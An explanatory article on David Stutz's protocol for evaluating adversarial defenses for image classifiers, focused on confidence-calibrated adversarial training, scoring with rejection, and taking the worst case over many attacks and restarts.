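# David Stutz on evaluating adversarial defenses across many threat models and with rejection

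## Adversarial examples and the defense behind Stutz's protocol

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network label a photograph of a frog as a truck. Researchers described such inputs as early as 2004, but adversarial examples became widely known only after two groups rediscovered them in 2013 and 2014. Many papers have since proposed defenses, which are ways to build or train a classifier to withstand these changes. Testing a defense has proved about as hard as inventing one, because a tester who finds no adversarial examples may just have searched badly.

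David Stutz is a machine learning researcher who has worked on both problems. He did his PhD at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken under Bernt Schiele and Matthias Hein and defended it in July 2022. He then joined DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) full-time, where he had been an intern. His way of testing grew out of a defense called confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which he, Hein and Schiele presented in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020) at the machine learning conference ICML. His thesis, *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2022), gives a fuller account. In its acknowledgements, he recalls "many heated debates regarding experimental setup and evaluation" with Hein. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page *David Stutz (PhD Student)* links to his blog.

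### Threat models and norms

No classifier can withstand every alteration. An attacker allowed to change anything could paint a truck over the frog, and "truck" would then be the right answer. A defense therefore comes with a threat model, the set of alterations an attacker is allowed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term more broadly to include the attacker's goals and knowledge. They insist on a stated threat model because without one, no experiment could contradict the claim that a defense works.

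The usual threat model for images limits the size of the change an attacker can make, which can be measured in several ways. A picture of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. One attacker might shift every number by 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps on a screen, while another might turn a single black pixel white. An Lp norm measures the size of either change as a single number.

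| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 0.03 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any single value | 0.03 | 1 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| L1 | sum of all changes | 92.2 | 3 |
| L0 | number of values changed | 3,072 | 3 |

The two alterations are nearly the same size in L2. The white pixel is more than thirty times larger than the faint change in L∞, but about a thousand times smaller in L0. The choice of norm therefore largely determines which attacks count, and a classifier that withstands faint changes across the whole image may still be fooled by one bright pixel.

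The largest change allowed is called epsilon (ε). On CIFAR-10, Stutz trained with an L∞ limit of 0.03. Much larger limits stop making sense because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can beat guessing. They also concede that Lp limits match real attackers poorly, since someone who wants to fool a malware detector has no reason to keep the change small. They still defend using these limits, arguing that a system that fails under this narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a realistic one, although passing proves much less.

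The attacker's knowledge also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and so must estimate those responses from many queries, try random alterations, or build adversarial examples on a similar model and hope they also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, on the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. They also recommend running black-box attacks to check the white-box ones. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so if a black-box attack does better, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

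### Adversarial training

The most widely used defense when Stutz was writing was adversarial training (AT), in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The standard version, from Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, is a min-max problem:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, and f the classifier with weights w. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and E denotes the average over the data. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the most damaging alteration within the limit, and the outer minimum represents a trainer choosing weights that keep the loss low despite that alteration.

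Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random alteration within the limit. It then repeatedly computes whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and cuts back any change larger than ε and any value outside the range from 0 to 1. Some trainers attack every image in a batch, while others attack only half, which preserves more accuracy on ordinary images but usually makes the network somewhat less robust.

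Stutz set out to address two known weaknesses of adversarial training. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it tends to protect only against the threat model used in training, so a slightly larger alteration, or one limited by another norm, often still causes a misclassification.

### Why so many evaluations failed

An attack yields solid evidence only when it finds an adversarial example, which shows that the classifier is vulnerable and which anyone can check. If it finds none, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be poor. Random testing does not establish robustness either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

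Attacks often fail because of gradient masking. PGD follows the slope of the loss, and some defenses flatten or scramble that slope without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find them, and the defense looks strong. An attacker who knows how the defense works can estimate the slope by other means or maximize a different quantity. Attacks that use such knowledge are called adaptive attacks, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without them to be of very limited use. They report that later work quickly showed that most proposed defenses had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely, and that only about one paper re-examined old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

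As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist, dated February 2019, which Stutz cites as the best practice he followed. His protocol includes several of its items: using attacks that differ from the one used in training, starting each from several random points, scoring the attacks image by image instead of comparing their averages, trying broader threat models when a defense is said to be general, and, if a defense leaves some inputs unclassified, reporting how much this hurts performance on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues also ask for public code, and Stutz and his co-authors released theirs, including the attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn, though, that a useless defense could satisfy every item.

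That warning proved correct within a year or so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and almost all of the thirteen had been tested this way. Breaking them took no new techniques, because the original evaluators had the right tools but applied them poorly.

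One of the thirteen defenses is especially relevant to CCAT because it also rejects inputs. It pairs an ordinary classifier with ten detectors, one per class. The classifier predicts a class, that class's detector scores the image, and the system rejects the image if the score is too low. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought the original evaluation was sound, until they looked at what its adaptive attack maximized. After fooling the classifier, the attack raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, but only the predicted class's detector decides whether the image is rejected. An attack can use its whole allowance raising another detector's score and still have its image rejected. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, pushing the classifier towards that class and raising its detector's score, and kept the best result. With the threshold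 set to reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy under attack dropped from 30% to 11%.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen papers to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen defenses is not a failure rate for defenses in general. Some of the defenses kept part of their robustness, and CCAT was not in the set. Their finding that no single attack would have been enough for all thirteen does carry over to other defenses, as does their conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If that is right, running a long list of standard attacks cannot replace working out how a given defense might break.

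### How CCAT works

AT trains the model to classify adversarial examples correctly and with high confidence, where confidence is the highest class probability the model outputs. CCAT instead trains the model to have low confidence on adversarial examples, so that a simple confidence threshold can reject them. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the key idea as making confidence decay with distance from the original image. The procedure in the thesis is as follows.

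1. Take a batch of training images and attack half of them. For each, look for the alteration within the L∞ limit that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
2. Compute a weight from the size of the alteration found: λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. Build a target for the altered image by mixing two distributions over the K classes. The correct label gets weight λ, and the uniform distribution, which gives every class probability 1/K, gets weight 1 − λ.
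4. Update the model on the altered half with these targets and on the unaltered half with ordinary labels.
5. At test time, reject every input on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold.

Unlike the attack in AT, the attack in step 1 maximizes the model's confidence in a wrong answer. PGD usually lowers the probability of the correct class, which can fail against a model that rejects unsure predictions. Suppose it lowers the correct class to 5% and the remaining 95% spreads evenly over nine others. The label is now wrong, but its confidence is under 11%, so the model rejects the image and the attack fails. The objective from step 1 is used again later to test the finished model.

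The exponent ρ in step 2, set to 10, makes the target approach the uniform distribution quickly as the alteration grows. For an alteration of half the allowed size, λ is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is then about 0.101, barely above the 0.1 of a pure guess. With ρ set to 1, it would have been 0.55. Even at a tenth of the allowed size, λ is down to 0.35, so the model has to go from sure to unsure within a small fraction of the limit. Over most of the permitted range the target is almost flat, and Stutz reasons that a model that has learned a uniform output up to the limit has no reason to change it just past the limit. Label smoothing, an older technique, also mixes labels with the uniform distribution, but in a fixed proportion that doesn't depend on how much the image has been altered.

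Stutz suspects that AT fails outside its threat model because high confidence does not extrapolate sensibly. A model should confidently label a picture of a 2 and slightly altered versions of it as "2", but a large enough alteration can turn the picture into a 7, or into a blend of the two that is no digit at all and justifies no confident answer. Low confidence remains sensible wherever there is no data. A model that has learned to be unsure at the edge of the training region could therefore stay unsure under larger alterations and other norms, without ever having seen them. His earlier work is consistent with this hypothesis, since he had found that adversarial examples tend to leave the region where real images lie, and low confidence is a reasonable response to an input from outside it. Whether a trained network will extrapolate this way is still a conjecture, and testing it is a large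 part of the protocol's purpose.

The thesis also includes a small proof, contributed by Hein, of AT's other weakness, the loss of accuracy. In its example, only two inputs exist, 0 and ε, with different correct labels, and 0 occurs with probability p₀. An attacker can move either input exactly onto the other, so AT trains the model toward both labels at the same point. The best the model can do is predict the more common label everywhere, for an error of min(p₀, 1 − p₀), or 30% if 0 makes up 70% of the data. Leaving half of each batch unaltered does not help. CCAT gives the altered input a nearly uniform target, which removes the contradiction, and the error on unaltered inputs is zero as long as λ at distance ε is below the smaller of p₀/(1 − p₀) and (1 − p₀)/p₀. The formula in step 2 makes λ exactly zero at that distance, so the condition always holds.

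Stutz takes this to show that CCAT can combine accuracy with robustness, but in this toy example the proof supports only the claim about accuracy. An attacker who changes 0 to ε produces an input identical to a genuine ε, so no rejection rule can tell the two apart. The example also depends on images of different classes being within ε of each other, which is a concern mainly when the limit on perturbations is large.

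Before testing CCAT, a tester has to decide how to count rejections, how hard to attack, and which threat models to try. The usual error rate doesn't account for rejections, and a model that rejected every input would never make a mistake. Attack strength matters because standard attacks optimize the wrong quantity, and nearly all of the thirteen broken defenses had survived their authors' own adaptive attacks. The choice of threat models matters because CCAT trains only on L∞ alterations up to ε, while its main claim is about alterations outside that range.

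## How rejected inputs are counted

Robust test error (RErr), the usual score for a defense, is the share of test images that a model misclassifies when an attacker may alter each one. Counting rejections as mistakes would give CCAT no credit for its low confidence, but ignoring them would reward a model for rejecting everything. Stutz's protocol therefore limits how many good images a model may reject, then counts mistakes among the inputs it accepts.

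### Setting the threshold

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold, τ, so that the model accepts at least 99% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly (a 99% true positive rate, or TPR). They choose τ using the last 1,000 images of the test set. A model that classifies 900 of these correctly may reject at most nine of the 900. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, τ is about 0.6 for CCAT and 0.56 for AT. They run the attacks on the first 1,000 test images, so no image is used both to set τ and to test the model.

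Adversarial examples are not used to choose the confidence threshold τ, so nobody can tune it to the attacks in the test. Every model, including AT and ordinary networks, can reject inputs by confidence and may reject up to the same share of correctly classified images. There is no limit on rejecting misclassified images, so rejection also lowers the error rate on unaltered images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, that rate fell from 10.1% to 8.7% for CCAT and from 16.6% to 15.1% for AT.

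The exact TPR matters little for attacks of the kind used in training. Lowering it from 99% to 98% reduces robust test error on SVHN from 39.1% to 37.6% for CCAT and from 56.0% to 53.7% for AT. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error drops by half a point and AT's stays the same.

### Three versions of robust test error

The standard version, for N test images xₙ with correct labels yₙ, is

RErr = (1/N) · Σₙ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of 1[f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ]

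The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if any allowed change δ leads to a wrong label, regardless of the model's confidence.

The confidence-thresholded version divides errors by inputs that pass, where c(x) is the model's confidence on input x:

- errors = Σₙ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε with c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ of 1[f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ]
- passing = Σₙ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of 1[c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ]
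- RErr(τ) = errors / passing

An image now counts as an error only if the model misclassifies some version of it and accepts that version, and it counts toward the total if the model accepts any version. With τ = 0 the model accepts everything, so the formula gives standard RErr.

Nobody can check every alteration, so Stutz computes a third version from just two inputs per image, the original xₙ and the most damaging adversarial example found, x̃ₙ:

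- errors = Σₙ max{ 1[f(xₙ) ≠ yₙ and c(xₙ) ≥ τ], 1[f(x̃ₙ) ≠ yₙ and c(x̃ₙ) ≥ τ] }
- passing = Σₙ max{ 1[c(xₙ) ≥ τ], 1[c(x̃ₙ) ≥ τ] }

He points out two special cases that this formula handles correctly. In case (a), the model labels the original example correctly but rejects it, then accepts an adversarial example that it mislabels. In case (b), the model mislabels and rejects the original example, but accepts an adversarial example that it also mislabels. The formula counts both cases as errors.

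Stutz calls the third version an upper bound "assuming that our attack is perfect". A perfect attack finds an accepted, wrongly labeled version of an image whenever one exists, so the number of errors is exact. The total may still be too small, because the model might reject both xₙ and x̃ₙ but accept some other alteration that the attack was not designed to find. Dividing by too small a total makes the error rate too high. Real attacks miss some adversarial examples and so undercount errors, and the result can fall below the true error.

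### A ten-image example

Suppose a tester attacks ten images with these results:

| Images | Original | Adversarial example | Errors | Passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | correct, accepted | wrong, rejected | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | correct, accepted | wrong, accepted | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | correct, rejected | wrong, accepted | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | wrong, rejected | wrong, rejected | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | wrong, accepted | wrong, accepted or rejected | 1 | 1 |
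| 10 | | | 4 | 9 |

Standard RErr is 10/10, since every image has a version the model gets wrong. Thresholded RErr is 4/9, or 44%. The first five images stay in the total because the model accepts their originals. If the tester divided only by the number of accepted adversarial examples, the score would leave out the images on which the defense worked.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of successful adversarial examples that the model fails to reject. It covers only images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered. Eight images meet this condition, and all have successful adversarial examples. The model accepts three of those examples, so the FPR is 3/8.

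This model breaks the 99% rule because it rejects one of the eight originals it labels correctly, or 12.5%. In any set of ten images, rejecting even one correctly labeled original would exceed the 1% allowance.

### What rejection changes in the numbers

In the 2020 paper, Stutz and colleagues scored the same models with and without rejection, using their confidence-maximizing attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03. The CCAT model used ρ = 10, as in their main results.

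| Dataset | Model | RErr without rejection | RErr with rejection | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | AT | 56.9% | 54.9% | 0.55 |
| SVHN | CCAT | 91.0% | 38.5% | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 61.3% | 60.9% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 95.0% | 63.0% | 0.60 |

Nearly all of CCAT's robustness comes from rejection. Without it, an attacker could make CCAT mislabel more than 90% of images. Rejection improves AT by at most two points, because AT is usually confident when an attack succeeds. With rejection, CCAT does much better than AT on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

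The last column shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which many papers on detecting adversarial examples report. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen, correctly classified original input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen successful adversarial example, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

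Stutz and colleagues leave AUC out of their main results because they care only about the end of the curve near 99% TPR. Most of the curve describes thresholds that are useless in practice, such as one that rejects a third of all good images, yet these thresholds contribute to the area. The researchers also tried interpolating the curve to find the threshold, but found that this distorted the results near 100% TPR.

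Their experiments show that the choice of score can change which model looks best. On SVHN, CCAT with ρ = 1 has the highest AUC, 0.74, and an RErr of 43.0%. With ρ = 6, AUC drops to 0.64, but RErr is 32.8%, the lowest of all the settings. Choosing by AUC would therefore add about ten percentage points of error at the threshold in use. AUC and RErr give the same ranking of AT and CCAT in this experiment. On CIFAR-10, AT has the higher AUC and the lower RErr.

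Stutz and colleagues prefer RErr to FPR because RErr counts every accepted mistake, including mistakes on images that the model gets wrong without any attack. FPR leaves those out, so it never counts case (b). Stutz also calls RErr "even more conservative" than FPR plus the error on unaltered images. This is true of which mistakes count, but the RErr percentage can be lower than that sum. In the ten-image example, FPR is 37.5% and the error on accepted originals is 1/8, or 12.5%, which add up to 50%, while RErr is 44%.

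Strictly defined, FPR has another weakness in that it ignores attacks that fail because the model still gives the right label, which is how AT resists most of the attacks it survives. Stutz and colleagues seem to avoid this problem in their published FPRs by using a larger denominator. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they report an RErr of 100.0% but an FPR of 93.0%. If the attacker gets an accepted mistake on every image, the strict definition should give an FPR close to 100%. The 93.0% makes sense if they divided by all test images, including the roughly 7% that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

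The choice between RErr and FPR affects the comparison on CIFAR-10. When all L∞ attacks of the size used in training are combined, AT's FPR is 12.3 points lower than CCAT's (47.6% against 59.9%), but its RErr is only 5.7 points lower (62.7% against 68.4%). The gap is smaller in RErr because RErr also counts mistakes on unaltered images, and AT makes more of them. On SVHN, CCAT scores about 17 points lower than AT on both measures.

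### The cost of rejecting slightly altered images

Under thresholded RErr, rejecting an altered image does not count as an error, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, giving the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign. The car may have no suitable response, and a person may have to take over. An attacker who can force such rejections does some damage even if the car never misreads a sign.

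One proposal assigns each rejection a loss ℓ(r) between 0 and 1 that depends on the size r of the alteration. The loss is 1 for rejecting an unaltered image and never rises as the alteration grows, because large alterations are harder to classify and rejection may then be the best option. In the step version, the loss is 1 for alterations up to a fraction α₀ of the size limit ε, and 0 for larger ones. In the ramp version, it falls gradually, as (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. The attacker picks the allowed alteration that gives the model the highest loss, with an accepted mistake counting as 1. The total robust loss is the average of these highest losses over all images.

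Chen and colleagues also want a score that does not depend on choosing one cost in advance. Their robust error at α is the share of images that meet at least one of two conditions:

- some alteration no larger than αε makes the model reject the image or mislabel it;
- some alteration no larger than ε produces an accepted mistake.

Plotting this share for α from 0 to 1 gives a curve that anyone can use to calculate the total robust loss for a particular application. For the step cost, the loss is the height of the curve at α₀. Every rejection counts as an error at α = 1, while only rejections of unaltered images count at α = 0.

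In the ten-image example, the error at α = 0 is 5/10, because the last five images each have an accepted mistake or an original that the model rejects or gets wrong. At α = 1, the error is 10/10, because the model rejects adversarial examples of the first five. Between these values, the error depends on how small an alteration triggers a rejection. If the smallest such alteration is a tenth of the limit for three of the first five images and six tenths for the other two, the loss with a step cost at α₀ = 0.2 is 8/10. With a ramp cost and t = 1, the three images count as 0.9 each and the two as 0.4 each, so the loss is (5 + 2.7 + 0.8)/10, or 0.85. Thresholded RErr is 4/9 in every case.

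CCAT does very badly on this measure. The table gives the total robust loss that Chen and colleagues found with a step cost, for L∞ attacks within the training limit. They also let AT reject inputs by confidence, and include MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Model | α₀ = 0 | α₀ = 0.05 | α₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AT | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
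| SVHN | AT | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| SVHN | CCAT | 0.547 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the limit is 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so α₀ = 0.05 is less than half a step. Within that distance, an attacker could make CCAT fail on every test image, though in most cases only by getting the image rejected. AT's loss hardly changes within the same distance.

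CCAT's training target makes this outcome likely. The target probability for the correct class is about 0.64 at 5% of the limit and about 0.58 at 6%, while CCAT's threshold on SVHN is about 0.6. A network that learned its targets perfectly would therefore start rejecting adversarially altered images between 5% and 6% of the limit, even if it still ranked the correct class first. The steep drop in confidence is meant to carry over to larger alterations, but it also leads to rejections of tiny ones.

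Stutz's count is reasonable if a rejected image goes to a person who has time to look at it, because an attacker then gains little by forcing rejections. It is a poor fit for the car. A loss of 1.000 is a worst-case result. It means that a harmful tiny alteration exists for every image, not that CCAT rejects most images with a little camera noise.

In the same experiments, CCAT does worse than AT on all three datasets even at α₀ = 0, where rejecting altered images carries no penalty, although the difference on SVHN is tiny. Stutz and colleagues had found CCAT far ahead on SVHN. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to their stronger attack, which targets each wrong class separately and tries several step sizes. On their SVHN models, the attack from the CCAT paper left 64.1% of images safe, and the new attack left 45.3%. An image counts as safe if the model accepts the original with the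 correct label and either rejects the altered version or labels it correctly. The two studies are not fully comparable, since Chen and colleagues trained their own CCAT models, let every model reject about 5% of correct originals on SVHN and CIFAR-10 instead of 1%, and were promoting a competing defense. CCAT kept one clear advantage on MNIST. With a limit of 0.4 instead of the 0.3 used in training, 75.5% of images stayed safe with CCAT and none with AT.

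### How much rejection can achieve

Confidence may not be the best signal for rejection. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang and colleagues, 2022), as Chen and colleagues summarize it, combines ordinary confidence with "true confidence", the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When the model's confidence is above one half, the two numbers together separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If the answer is right, the true confidence equals the confidence, so it is also above one half. If the answer is wrong, the true confidence must be below one half, because the class probabilities sum to one.

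Computing true confidence requires the correct label, which nobody has at test time. Pang and colleagues therefore train an extra part of the network to estimate it, but an attacker can fool the estimate as well. When Chen and colleagues attacked both parts together, 48.8% of CIFAR-10 images stayed safe, compared with 50.0% for AT with plain confidence. The results on SVHN and MNIST were similarly close, so the learned estimate did not visibly improve robustness under these attacks.

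A more general limit comes from Florian Tramèr, who had led the study that broke thirteen defenses. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, also from 2022, he proved that a model that withstands alterations up to ε with rejection can be turned into a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2 without it. The construction is short:

1. Take an altered image that lies within ε/2 of its original.
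2. Search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an input that the rejecting model accepts.
3. Output the label that the model gives to that input.

The search always finds an input that the model accepts, because the original is within the search range and the model accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the original, where the model either rejects or answers correctly, so the label is correct.

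The search is far too slow to run on real images, so rejecting may still be much easier than classifying in practice. The theorem is mainly useful for checking claims. A high score with rejection at some limit implies that an equally accurate classifier without rejection exists at half that limit. If nobody has come close to building such a classifier, a weak attack is the more likely explanation for the score.

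The SVHN results of Chen and colleagues illustrate the check. Under the attack from the CCAT paper, with a limit of 16/255, twice the training limit, CCAT appeared safe on 62.3% of images. By Tramèr's theorem, that would imply a classifier with 62.3% accuracy under attack at 8/255 without rejection. In the same experiments, AT reached 45.1% at 8/255, and TRADES, a well-known variant of AT, reached 52.0%. The ten-point lead over TRADES would have been reason enough to doubt the attack. The stronger attack reduced CCAT's figure from 62.3% to 9.1%.

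## Taking the worst case over many attacks and restarts

An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists. Measured robust test error is therefore a lower bound on the true error, except for the slight overestimate that rejection can introduce.

Lower bounds make it hard to compare defenses. If a search finds nearly every adversarial example for one model but only half for another, the second model looks more robust even when the true errors are equal. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a guide on Nicholas Carlini's website, warns that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail. Stutz's protocol therefore runs an attack built for CCAT and several others, restarts most of them many times, and keeps the most damaging result for each image.

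### An attack that maximizes confidence

The protocol uses two versions of PGD. The usual one, PGD-CE, maximizes the cross-entropy loss and so lowers the probability of the correct class. PGD-Conf uses the objective from CCAT's training, the highest probability of any wrong class:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of fₖ(x + δ)

Here fₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Training runs this attack for only 40 iterations per image. In testing, Stutz and colleagues run the attack for 1,000 iterations:

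1. Start from the unaltered image (a zero start), or from an alteration with a random direction and a random size up to ε (a random start).
2. Compute the objective, and work out for each value in the image whether raising or lowering it would increase the objective.
3. Average these directions with those of earlier iterations, giving the earlier ones a weight of 0.9. This is momentum, which smooths the path.
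4. Try a step in the averaged direction, starting with a step size of 0.001, and cut back anything outside the allowed range.
5. Run the model on the result. If the objective has increased, keep the step. Otherwise, return to the previous point and divide the step size by 1.1. This is backtracking.
6. After 1,000 iterations, return the alteration with the highest objective found at any point.

Backtracking requires one extra run of the model per iteration. It stops the attack from jumping back and forth across a narrow peak, but it also means the attack only moves uphill. If the starting point leads to a low peak, the attack stays there while its steps shrink, and only a restart can help.

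The starting point matters for a similar reason. Standard PGD starts by changing each input value by a random amount between −ε and ε. With 3,072 values, the largest change is almost always close to ε, where CCAT's confidence is nearly flat. Starting from the unchanged input (a zero start) puts the attack where confidence still varies steeply, which probably explains why it works well against CCAT.

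*Evaluation Methodology for Attacks against Confidence Thresholding Models* (Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot, 2019) had already proposed maximizing confidence. As Stutz and colleagues describe it, the method runs a separate attack toward each wrong class and keeps the most confident result, which takes nine attacks for a ten-class problem. PGD-Conf makes one run and follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability. This takes less computation, but the run may settle early on a class that looks promising and miss another that would have ended with higher confidence.

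### The attacks and the number of runs

For L∞ alterations, the protocol makes 84 runs on each of 1,000 test images:

| Attack | Type | Iterations per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-CE | white-box | 200 | 50 |
| PGD-Conf | white-box | 1,000 | 11 |
| Query-Limited | black-box | 1,000 | 11 |
| Simple | black-box | 1,000 | 10 |
| Square | black-box | 5,000 | 1 |
| Geometry | black-box | 1,000 | 1 |
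| Total | | | 84 |

PGD-Conf and Query-Limited each use one zero start and ten random starts. Query-Limited is PGD with gradients estimated from the model's outputs, while the other black-box attacks don't use gradients. Simple, for example, changes individual pixels by the full ε. All four black-box attacks in the table maximize the same objective as PGD-Conf, so they also take rejection into account.

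The runs add up to 48,000 iterations per image. The protocol also includes 5,000 random alterations, which are not counted in the total of 84. Another attack, Corner Search, applies only to L0 alterations. It runs once, for 200 iterations, and, like PGD-CE, does not take the confidence threshold into account.

### Keeping the worst result for each image

Stutz's protocol pools the results of all runs and keeps, for each image, the adversarial example with the highest confidence. Many evaluations instead report a separate error rate for each attack, or an average. Suppose two attacks target three images that the model labels correctly and accepts at a confidence threshold of 0.6. The table shows the model's confidence in the wrong label after each attack.

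| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85, accepted | 0.30, rejected | 0.85, accepted |
| 2 | 0.40, rejected | 0.72, accepted | 0.72, accepted |
| 3 | 0.35, rejected | 0.50, rejected | 0.50, rejected |
| RErr | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each attack alone gives an error of 1/3, and so does their average. An attacker who can try both succeeds on two of the three images, so the robust test error, which is meant to measure what such an attacker can achieve, is 2/3. The gap between the best single attack and the worst case depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap. If both attacks had succeeded only on image 1, combining them would still give an error of 1/3.

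### How much the extra search mattered

On SVHN, pooling the runs changed CCAT's result far more than AT's. Stutz and colleagues treated each of the 84 runs as a separate attack and listed the five most successful:

| RErr on SVHN | AT | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all runs | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| Best run | 52.1% | 23.6% |
| Second-best run | 52.0% | 13.7% |
| Third-best run | 51.9% | 13.6% |
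| Fourth-best run | 51.6% | 12.6% |
| Fifth-best run | 51.4% | 12.5% |

The best run against AT comes within four points of the worst-case error. Against CCAT, the best run, PGD-Conf from a zero start, misses about 15 points of error, or roughly 150 of the 1,000 images. Other runs broke those images, although none reached 14% error on its own. Different starts against CCAT therefore succeed on largely different images.

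A second experiment varied the settings of PGD-Conf. The next table combines some of the results with scores for larger sets of runs. The last column is AT's error minus CCAT's, in percentage points.

| Search on SVHN | AT | CCAT | CCAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, 300 iterations, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% | 35.5 |
| Zero start, 200 iterations | 46.2% | 5.0% | 41.2 |
| Zero start, 1,000 iterations | 49.9% | 22.8% | 27.1 |
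| Zero start, 2,000 iterations | 50.1% | 23.3% | 26.8 |
| PGD-Conf, zero and random starts | 54.9% | 38.5% | 16.4 |
| All 84 runs | 56.0% | 39.1% | 16.9 |

CCAT mislabels and accepts about 2.1% of unaltered images, so an error of 2.6% means that the attack without backtracking caused almost no additional errors. A tester who stopped there would have reported that CCAT had less than a tenth of AT's error. With 200 iterations and backtracking, which is enough to get close to AT's final error, CCAT's lead would have been 41 points, compared with 17 after the full search.

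In the table, doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 added only half a point to CCAT's error, so a tester watching a single run would have concluded that the search had finished. Random starts then added about 15 points. A single random start can be much weaker than a zero start, and in the same experiment one produced an error of only 5.2% after 2,000 iterations, but ten random starts succeed on images that the zero start misses.

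On SVHN, adding 73 runs of five other attacks to PGD-Conf raised CCAT's error by only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, adding the other attacks raised CCAT's error by 5.4 points and AT's by 1.8 points.

### Hard to attack, or not attacked hard enough

Stutz and colleagues take the large gap between single runs and the worst case as evidence that CCAT is "more difficult to 'crack'" than AT. An attacker needs more iterations, a better optimizer and many restarts to get the same result. But the gap could also mean that CCAT's true error is higher than 39.1%, because if each new start breaks images that earlier ones missed, more starts would probably break more. AT's measured error barely changes with extra search, so it is probably closer to its true error than CCAT's is.

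Both interpretations can be correct, since the first is about how hard adversarial examples are to find and the second is about how many exist. The second matters more for the published scores because robust test error is defined by whether an adversarial example exists, however long it takes to find.

In his thesis, Stutz discusses two evaluations of CCAT on CIFAR-10 that followed the 2020 paper. The first, from 2021, used Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that searches for a suitable combination of attack types, objectives and settings. The second, from 2022, used PGD-Conf with 100 restarts and a more careful backtracking rule, which needs nine extra runs of the model per iteration.

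| Evaluation of CCAT on CIFAR-10 | RErr |
|---|---|
| Original protocol, 84 runs | 68.4% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack, 3 attacks, ε = 8/255 | 60.5% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack, 8 attacks, ε = 8/255 | 73.1% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack, rerun by Stutz, ε = 0.03 | 65.6% |
| New backtracking rule, 100 iterations | 59.9% |
| 100 restarts, 1,000 iterations each | 92.5% |

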